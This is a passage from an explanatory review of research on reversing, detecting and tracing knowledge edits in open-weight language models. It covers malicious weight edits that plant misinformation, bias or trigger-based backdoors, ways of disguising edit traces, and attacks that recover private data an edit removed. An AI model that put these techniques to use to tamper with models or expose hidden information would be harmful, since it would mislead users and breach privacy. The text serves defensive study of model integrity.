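| 2 | 88.4 | 72.9 | 28.4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | 91.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| 10 | 93.9 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 93.9 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 62.6 |
| Best result (number deleted) | 94.5 (11) | 80.0 (14) | 80.0 (15) | 62.9 (10) |
| Edited object remains, 15 deleted | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 24.5 |

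The models differ largely because of where the edit ends up in the decomposition. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the update's rows and each component. In GPT-2 XL, the similarity to the first component was 0.98, so deleting that component alone reversed most edits. In GPT-J, it was 0.77 for the first component and 0.45 for the second. In LLaMA3-8B, none of the first four exceeded 0.37 on average, which fits the slow rise in that column.

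*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* claims to reverse up to 94% of edits, based on its best result, 94.5%, which applies only to GPT-2 XL. (The conference abstract gives 93%.) That result is well above 78%, the highest top-1 overlap in the original One Mask experiment, and the method needs far less information. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two experiments used different facts and One Mask's test didn't exclude failed edits in the same way. Deletion does much worse on Qwen2.5, where about a quarter of the edited objects remain.

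Finding the best number of components to delete required the original model's outputs, which a real user wouldn't have. This hardly matters for GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, where the results change little after the fifth deletion. But for LLaMA3-8B, stopping after three deletions would reverse 45% of edits instead of 80%.

The paper's sample outputs also show that top-1 overlap is only a loose measure of whether the reversed model states the original fact. The original LLaMA3-8B continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the reversed model with "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because the first word matches. GPT-2 XL originally called David Beckham a professional "soccer player" and after reversal a "footballer", which counts as a failure.

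### What the deletion damages

Reversal also destroyed part of the original matrix in the identity-matrix example, but this loss seems to have been small in the ROME experiments. On the prompts for the edited facts, the mean KL divergence from the original model fell from 6.04 to 0.009 on GPT-2 XL with 15 components deleted, and from 10.07 to 0.60 on LLaMA3-8B. On Qwen2.5, it fell from 8.99 only to 1.53.

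Youssef and colleagues also tested LLaMA3-8B on six standard tasks, including grammar judgements, sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. With 15 components deleted, the reversed models performed about as well as the edited ones, and their scores varied less. This suggests that the deletion did little further damage, though a comparison with edited models can't rule out damage from the edits themselves.

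They also deleted the top 0 to 15 components from unedited matrices and had the models continue 100 passages of ordinary text by five tokens. Across the 16 versions of each model, GPT-J produced an average of only 1.37 different continuations per passage, and LLaMA3-8B produced 1.36. Deleting the top components therefore seems to change either model's output little, at least in that one layer and for short continuations.

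This doesn't hold for every editing method. MEND, a meta-learning editor, changes six matrices at once. Deleting the top component of each one reversed 71% of its edits to GPT-J and almost eliminated the edited objects. Deleting a second component from each matrix lowered top-1 overlap to 11%. Since hardly any of the edit was left by then, the second deletion must have removed something the model needed.

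### Edits that don't stand out

MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, which leaves a weaker trace in each matrix. For single MEMIT edits, the best top-1 overlap was 55% on Qwen2.5, after deleting 33 components from every edited matrix, and 75% on Mistral-7B, after deleting 54. With 1,000 edits in one model, the best results fell to 47% on Qwen2.5 and 67% on Mistral-7B.

Reversing AlphaEdit edits requires deleting many more components. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, reversal reached 81% only after the researchers had deleted 475 of the 1,600 components in each edited matrix. On LLaMA3-8B, the best result was 64%, with 2,162 of each matrix's 4,096 components deleted. The researchers attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes edits less prominent. Deleting this many components is no longer a targeted removal of the edit. The test on six general tasks covered ROME edits with 15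 deletions, so it provides little evidence that a model would keep its general abilities after losing half the components of several matrices.

The results for AlphaEdit barely changed when one model contained 1,000 edits (81% and 63%). A large number of edits therefore doesn't necessarily prevent someone from removing all of them, but deleting components is too coarse for reversing only selected edits.

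### Thinning the components with gates

Jiang and colleagues assume that the owner knows which subject–relation pairs to reverse, such as Marie Curie and what she discovered. Their method needs neither the original object nor the edited one. Because the owner doesn't know the wording used for the edit, they write a prompt that rephrases the question for each fact.

The method splits the edited matrix into its strongest components (256 in GPT-2 XL, 512 in larger models) and a remainder that stays fixed. It then attaches a gate, a trainable number between 0 and 1, to every entry of the strongest components' u and v vectors. A gate near 1 keeps its entry, and a gate near 0 almost removes it. For GPT-2 XL, this requires 256 × (1,600 + 6,400) gates, or about two million.

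After gating, each vector is shorter than before, so the method stretches it back to its old length. With g for a vector of gates, ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication and ũ and ṽ for the new vectors, the operation is

$$\tilde{u}=\frac{g^{u}\odot u}{\|g^{u}\odot u\|}\,\|u\|,\qquad \tilde{v}=\frac{g^{v}\odot v}{\|g^{v}\odot v\|}\,\|v\|$$

The new matrix is the remainder plus the sum of all σũṽᵀ.

In an invented example, a component has strength 10 and v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Curie's key is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the key of a correct update is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the component's response to each is 5. Training then closes the first gate to almost 0 and leaves the other three at 0.9. The gated vector is about (0, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45), with a length of 0.78, and rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The response to Curie's key drops to about 0, while the response to the other key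 rises to 5.8, compared with 4.5 without rescaling. The overshoot is large here because the gate removed one of only four entries. Closing a few gates in a vector with thousands of entries would matter much less.

Rescaling keeps each component at full strength, so the gates change only the directions of u and v. In the identity-matrix example, the largest component has u = v = (1, 0, 0). A gate would shrink the only nonzero entry and rescaling would restore it, so the gates couldn't reverse that edit. The gates can reverse an edit only if the vectors have many nonzero entries, some of which matter more to one subject than to another.

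Rescaling nevertheless helps preserve other edits. When Jiang and colleagues left it out for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the share of kept facts on which the model still matched the edited model fell from 74% to 61%. One likely reason is that all gates start at 0.9, so without rescaling, a component with gates on both sides would begin training at 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of its strength.

### A stand-in for the original model

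Training needs a target, and the original model isn't available. The researchers therefore build a reference model by deleting all the dominant components, as in the method of Youssef and colleagues. They use its predictions only for the chosen facts. The first loss is the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token probabilities and those of the gated model, averaged over the n prompts for these facts:

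$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,p_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{gated}}(\cdot\,|\,p_i)\right)$$

On its own, this loss would allow the gates to remove every edit, since the reference model has lost them all. The second loss limits how much the gates change the matrix's output at tokens other than the last token of the subject. With D for the dominant part of the matrix before gating, D′ for the same part afterwards, and k for the key at token j of prompt i, the loss is

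$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{j\in T_i}\left\|(D-D')\,k_{i,j}\right\|^2$$

where T contains all the tokens of the prompt except the last one of the subject's name. In "Marie Curie discovered", the gates may change the output at "Curie" freely but pay for changes at "discovered". This pushes them towards changes that affect only the chosen subjects. Neither loss mentions the edits to keep, because the owner doesn't know what they are.

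The total loss is a weighted sum, with weights of 10 and 100 for reversing 50 CounterFact facts at once. Without the second loss, agreement on the kept facts fell from 74% to 23% for ROME on GPT-2 XL, close to the 21% that remains when all dominant components are deleted. The researchers also add small random changes to the subject's key during training so the gates work for more than one wording. For editors that change several layers, they train the gates one layer at a time, from the highest to the lowest.

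### Gates compared with a mask

A binary mask either keeps a weight or sets it to zero for every input. A gate applies to one entry of one component. Because each weight is a sum over all components, changing the gates can increase a weight, decrease it or reverse its sign. This gives training more ways to weaken the response to one key while preserving the response to another.

One Mask can reuse a trained mask on new edits, which is an advantage over gates. Gates fit one edited matrix and one list of facts, so they need new training for each new list. Training gates doesn't require the original model, but the gates inherit the reference model's errors.

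Jiang and colleagues take successful selective reversal as evidence that each edit occupies few entries of the dominant components. The evidence is indirect, since many small changes to the gates could have the same effect as closing a few. Selective reversal does show that edits in one matrix are separable to some degree, which a mask shared by all edits can't show.

### Reversing 50 edits out of 100

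In the main experiment, the researchers made 100 edits to a model and reversed 50 of them. They compared the gates with deleting the dominant components outright and with re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to move the 50 chosen facts back towards the reference model's predictions. Re-editing is an important baseline because it uses the same information and existing software.

The table gives CounterFact results as percentages, averaged over two runs. The first number in each cell is the top-1 overlap with the original model on the reversed facts. The second is the share of kept facts on which the new model's most likely next token still matches the edited model's.

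| Model and editor | Deletion | Re-editing | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 95 / 21 | 85 / 85 | 96 / 74 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 83 / 48 | 79 / 90 | 82 / 84 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 83 / 34 | 81 / 96 | 84 / 84 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 79 / 31 | 76 / 91 | 76 / 84 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 61 / 24 | 59 / 77 | 59 / 55 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 51 / 35 | 51 / 79 | 50 / 57 |

The gates reverse about as many edits as deletion does and keep many more of the other edits. They rarely do much better than deletion on the reversed facts, which is unsurprising because deletion supplies their training target. For MEMIT on LLaMA3-8B, that target matches the original model on only 61% of the prompts.

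The second numbers overstate how well the gates preserve the kept facts. Deletion removes nearly all ROME edits from GPT-2 XL, yet 21% of the kept facts still count as preserved, probably because the original and edited models predict the same token on these rephrased prompts. If we exclude these prompts, the gates preserve about 53 of the remaining 79 percentage points, or two thirds. For MEMIT on LLaMA3-8B, the same calculation gives 31 of 76, or about two fifths.

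Re-editing keeps more of the other edits than the gates do in every row of the table. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset also used in editing research, the gates often keep more. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, re-editing kept 47% of the other edits and the gates kept 77%, while both reversed nearly all the chosen ones. For MEMIT on Mistral-7B, re-editing kept 56% and the gates kept 85%. GPT-J is an exception, with re-editing keeping 79% and the gates 69% after MEMIT edits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing does more damage when the same subjects occur repeatedly. Re-editing's results on ZsRE also vary widely between the two runs, so some of these gaps are uncertain.

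For reversing a single malicious edit, re-editing seems better than the gates. When the researchers reversed one fact at a time on GPT-J and LLaMA2-7B, re-editing kept between 96% and almost 100% of the other edits, depending on the editor and dataset, while the gates kept between 56% and 97%. The two methods were usually about equally successful at reversing the chosen fact.

### The wording of the original edit

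The main results have a serious weakness, because the reversed facts were tested with the same rephrased prompts used to train the gates. A user may well ask the question in the attacker's original wording, where the edit's effect is usually strongest. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the original prompts separately, for ROME edits to CounterFact facts.

| Model | Rephrased prompts | Original editing prompts |
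|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 49% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 46% |

Before reversal, top-1 overlap on the original prompts was between 0% and 5%, so the gates transfer to unseen wording. But they fail on 41% to 54% of the prompts that matter most to an attacker. Agreement on the kept facts is higher in this test, between 89% and 100%.

Gates on v change which keys trigger a component, and gates on u change what it writes. On LLaMA3-8B, gating both u and v reversed 46% of edits on the original prompts, compared with only 12% for v alone and 1% for u alone.

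The researchers also forced edited CounterFact models to begin with the original model's first token and compared the tokens that followed, up to a length of ten, which agreed 37% to 57% of the time. They take this as evidence that the first token strongly influences the rest, which supports training on it alone, though around half of the later tokens still differed.

### Fifty edits out of a thousand

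With 1,000 edits in the model and 50 to reverse, those 50 are harder to separate from the other 950. The researchers left out ROME, which performs poorly with so many successive edits. The next table has the same format as the one for 100 edits and again uses rephrased prompts.

| Dataset, model and editor | Re-editing | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 73 / 74 | 79 / 61 |
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 79 / 89 | 80 / 76 |
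| CounterFact, LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 0 / 100 | 30 / 28 |
| CounterFact, LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 62 / 56 | 55 / 44 |
| ZsRE, GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 100 / 41 | 98 / 72 |
| ZsRE, GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 100 / 58 | 98 / 81 |
| ZsRE, LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 0 / 90 | 2 / 38 |
| ZsRE, LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 37 / 14 | 46 / 43 |

On GPT-2 XL, the gates still reverse most of the chosen edits, but on CounterFact they now lose between a quarter and two fifths of the other edits. Re-editing still keeps more of them on CounterFact and the gates still keep more on ZsRE, except for MEMIT on LLaMA3-8B.

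Both methods fail in that combination. Re-editing leaves the model almost unchanged, while the gates remove most of the other edits and reverse few of the chosen ones. The edited model's predictions had moved far from the original's, with a KL divergence of about 17 on CounterFact, compared with 3.8 after 100 edits. A thousand MEMIT edits may have broken this model. If so, keeping its remaining edits would have little value, and the owner would do better to look for a clean copy.

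## What masks offer against malicious editing

Anyone can download an open-weight model, edit it and upload the result under the original name. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, describe such copies as a new channel for misinformation, because people increasingly ask language models their questions. In their example, an edited model answers that vaccines contain microchips. Holmov and colleagues present masks as a way to defend open-weight models by reversing such edits and blocking new ones. Since 38% of edits got past the block, reversal is the more promising use. Its value depends on what a defender needs to have before applying a mask.

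### What researchers have planted

Chen and colleagues tested ROME on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The edited models gave the planted answer to 45–90% of direct questions about everyday claims and 52–83% of those about specialist claims, from fields such as medicine and geology. The gap between everyday and specialist claims was wider when a question used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". The models then gave the planted answer to 23–72% of questions about everyday claims, but only 6–29% of those about specialist claims.

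They also planted single biased sentences, for example about women and mathematics. One such edit could make a model's answers more biased on unrelated questions about gender, and even on questions about race. *BadEdit* (2024) showed that weight edits can also plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. These edits had little effect on normal performance.

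*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of almost 6,900 cases covering misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour. On single-step questions, three current open models edited with ROME gave the planted answer 87% to 99% of the time. The planted facts had less influence on longer chains of reasoning. In one set of multi-step questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stated every planted fact after ROME edits, but reached the final answer that followed from them in only 21% of cases. Part of this gap reflects the model's general weakness at such questions, since it scored only 16% before editing.

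These edits are hard to detect from general test scores. Mao and colleagues gave the same Llama 3 model four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after ROME edits that inserted misinformation, bias or unsafe behaviour. No average score dropped by more than 1.3 percentage points for any of these three types of edit. This is unsurprising, because a broad test is unlikely to include a question about the edited fact.

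On prompts designed to detect side effects, where the edit should not have changed the answer, models edited with ROME kept their answers only 41% to 50% of the time, and models edited with MEMIT only 37% to 44%. Mao and colleagues call malicious edits stealthy, but the edits are stealthy on general benchmarks and not on these prompts. A defender who already suspects that a topic was edited can probably learn more from questions around that topic than from a general test.

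### Suspecting an edit

Suppose a school runs a copy of GPT-J from an unofficial source, and a pupil gets the answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton. The answer alone doesn't prove tampering, because when Baser and colleagues tested the unedited GPT-J, only about a third of its answers to factual prompts were correct.

If the school can get the original weights from the developer, it should compare them with the uploaded copy. Any difference beyond file format or rounding disproves the uploader's claim that the copy was the original. The school can then switch to the developer's version. It needs another remedy only if the original is unavailable, or if the copy also contains changes worth keeping, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) for school subjects.

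Without the original, the school could try a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities and internal vectors to distinguish edited from unedited facts. Mao and colleagues found that such classifiers detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy. But each classifier needed training on a particular editing method and did poorly on others. The school would also need a list of facts to check, because these classifiers work on one fact at a time.

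Holmov and colleagues suggest that detectors may work because all edits leave a common signature in the model's attention. The poor results on unfamiliar editors are evidence against a signature shared by all editing methods, although ROME and MEMIT could still share one.

Youssef and colleagues looked for signs of editing in the weights, which doesn't require a list of facts. A ROME update adds a multiple of one vector to every row of the matrix. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, it pushes more than 80% of the rows in the same direction, so the rows become more alike. The average cosine similarity between rows of GPT-J's matrix was 0.0002 before editing and between 0.0016 and 0.0053 afterwards, depending on the relation. Unedited matrices in the other layers had much lower values, so comparing layers can reveal which one was edited. This method doesn't work on LLaMA3-8B, where the update pushes about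 half of the rows each way and the similarity hardly changes.

They counted the different continuations per passage after deleting up to 15 components. This count does differ on LLaMA3-8B, averaging 1.36 with unedited weights and 1.84 with edited ones. For GPT-J, the averages were 1.37 and 2.46. The school would need to know the normal value for its model to interpret such a result.

### Tracing the planted answer

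After finding the edited layer, the school still doesn't know what the attacker changed. Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope to recover this information. It trains a model to output the edited object when the model contains the edited matrix. The input is always the same five artificial tokens, so it contains no information about the fact. The researchers inserted 600 edited matrices one at a time and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced the right object for each, such as "krypton". For editors that change several layers, they trained the layer before the edited ones. They kept the edited matrices fixed throughout.

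The table shows how often the method produced the right object for new edits, in per cent.

| Editor and model | Relations used in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME, LLaMA3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
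| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The method reaches up to 99% accuracy on some editors, as the abstract claims, but it fails completely on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues attribute this failure to the edited object being less strongly present in AlphaEdit's weights.

They describe the method as needing no access to the original matrix. That is true of using the mask but not of training it, because each ROME training matrix was the original matrix plus one edit. Someone with the original weights would therefore have to train the mask for the school.

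A separate classifier predicted the relation from the edited matrix. Choosing among 30 relations, it was right for 57% of ROME edits to GPT-J and 27% of those to LLaMA3-8B, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Even if both methods succeeded, the school would know only that the edit was about someone having "discovered krypton" and would still have to identify the subject.

The original weights make the subject much easier to find. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, recover it from the difference between the two versions. In the case of ROME, multiplying the update Δ by C, the matrix estimated from ordinary text, cancels the C⁻¹ in the formula:

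$$\Delta C=\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of the subject's key k. The school could compute a key for each name on a list of candidates and look for the one that points in the same direction as the rows. For batches of 10 to 100 edits, the corresponding method found 93% to 100% of the subjects on average, and it worked about as well on AlphaEdit as on MEMIT. The list must contain the right names.

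Once the school has the original weights, it can repair the model without tracing, but it may still want to know which false answers its pupils have received.

### Obtaining and applying a mask

Suppose the school has found the edited layer but doesn't have the original model. It can't train a mask itself, because training uses the original model's outputs and the original answers to a thousand or more facts. It would need someone else to supply a mask for GPT-J that fits the edited layer and the attacker's editing method.

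The retest by Baser and colleagues suggests that mistaking one MEMIT-family method for another reduces a mask's effectiveness only slightly. The published experiments don't test what happens when ROME is mistaken for MEMIT or the reverse, or when the edit is in a different layer from the mask.

The school must also trust the supplier. Bayazit and colleagues used masks to remove chosen facts from unedited models, so a malicious mask could remove facts from the school's model. But a trustworthy supplier who used the original model to train the mask could send the original matrix instead. For one matrix of GPT-J, the mask would take up about 8 megabytes and the original weights about 134 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, a saving too small to justify an approximate repair.

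A mask makes more sense than restoring the original matrix when the edited copy also has useful fine-tuning. Restoring the matrix would remove any fine-tuning in it, while a mask would keep the changes to the weights it doesn't switch off. It is unknown whether this works, because Holmov and colleagues trained and tested their masks on models that had been edited but not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may shift the weights enough that a mask made for the base model no longer works.

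Applying the mask takes a single multiplication, but it requires write access to the weights. The school couldn't do this with a model it uses through another company's service.

Checking the result is harder without the original model, since the school can't measure top-1 overlap. It can look up what Curie discovered and ask the model about it in several wordings. It should also ask the model a set of factual questions before and after masking. In the retest, the unedited GPT-J gave fewer correct answers with a mask than without one. If the school's copy contained no edit, a loss of this kind would be the mask's only effect.

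### What each method requires

The table compares One Mask with four other ways to restore the original answers. "Known answers" means the original answers to the facts used for training.

| Method | Original model | Known answers | List of edited facts | Access needed to apply it | Spares good edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Mask | For training | For training | No | Write access to the weights | No |
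| Deleting components | No, but it helps in choosing how many to delete | No | No | Write access to the weights | No |
| Gates (selective reversal) | No | No | Yes, as subject–relation pairs | Write access to the weights | Partly |
| MEMENTO's input vectors | For training | For training | No | Control of the model's input vectors | Only when the user leaves the vectors out |
| Reloading the weights | Yes | No | No | Write access to the weights | No |

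One Mask has the same basic requirement as reloading, but someone else can meet it in advance. Deleting components requires the least from a defender with no outside help, who must still find the edited layer and decide how many components to delete.

Gates spare more of the good edits, but Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already identified the harmful facts. If the detector misses a harmful edit, the edit will probably stay in the model, and if it flags a legitimate correction, the gates may reverse it. The assumption is demanding because detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar editors.

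### Are weight edits hard to reverse?

Mao and colleagues write that weight edits are difficult to revert without access to the original model. This seems to contradict Youssef and colleagues, who reversed up to 94% of ROME edits by deleting components of the edited matrix.

The contradiction comes mostly from a difference in scope. Mao and colleagues tested reversal only on in-context edits, not on weight edits. Their statement is too strong for ROME, especially on GPT-2 XL. It is more accurate for MEMIT and AlphaEdit on larger models, where deletion reversed fewer edits and sometimes removed half of a matrix's components.

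One Mask requires the original model for training, so it doesn't refute the statement. A defender who already had a suitable mask might still do better against AlphaEdit than deletion does. On Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights, masks restored 78% of the original predictions after AlphaEdit edits, compared with 64% for deletion. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different facts and different versions of the model.

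### Fine-tuning an edited model

Fine-tuning the school's copy might not erase the edit. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* Fine-tuning weakened the edits, but the share that survived varied with the model, the editor and the training method. Training only the edited layers removed edits effectively but slightly reduced performance on the new task.

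Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable defence, because a malicious edit can survive it and end up in models that other people build on the edited copy. Later fine-tuning may also undo some of the corrections a developer has made by editing.

### Backdoors, bias and disguised edits

Holmov and colleagues trained and tested masks only on CounterFact's false facts, each of which has an original and an edited object. A backdoor may have no such pair, and may be meant to change the model's behaviour on any input that contains the trigger, whatever the subject.

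A mask might still weaken a backdoor if the attacker planted it with a similar update to the same matrix. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't confirm this, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Researchers could easily test it by planting a backdoor themselves, since they would know the trigger.

Chen and colleagues found that editing one biased sentence into a model can affect its answers to unrelated questions. Restoring the original answer to the edited prompt therefore wouldn't show that these other answers had recovered. A proper test would measure bias across many questions in the original, edited and masked models.

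Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can disguise the traces an edit leaves in the weights, and nobody has shown that masks work on edits disguised this way.

### Reversing edits that should stay

Developers use the same editing methods to correct models. Youssef and colleagues give the example of updating the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. A mask trained to reverse edits in general doesn't distinguish true edits from false ones, so it could bring back the outdated answer along with "radium". If the school doesn't know which corrections its copy contained, it may not notice the loss.

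Edits that remove private information, such as someone's phone number, raise a more serious concern. Sun and colleagues warn that such an edit can expose what it was meant to hide, because an attacker with both versions of the weights can trace the change and then query the older model. They tested the whole procedure on batches of 100 MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, using lists of candidate subjects and prompts. The original answer was among the attack's top 20 guesses in 74% to 81% of cases and the first guess in about a third.

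A developer could try to prevent this by releasing only the edited version. But deleting components requires no other version, so it might still restore the phone number. Anyone who downloaded a mask published as a defence against malicious edits could use it the same way. The mask experiments replaced public facts with false ones, so they don't show how often private information would return.
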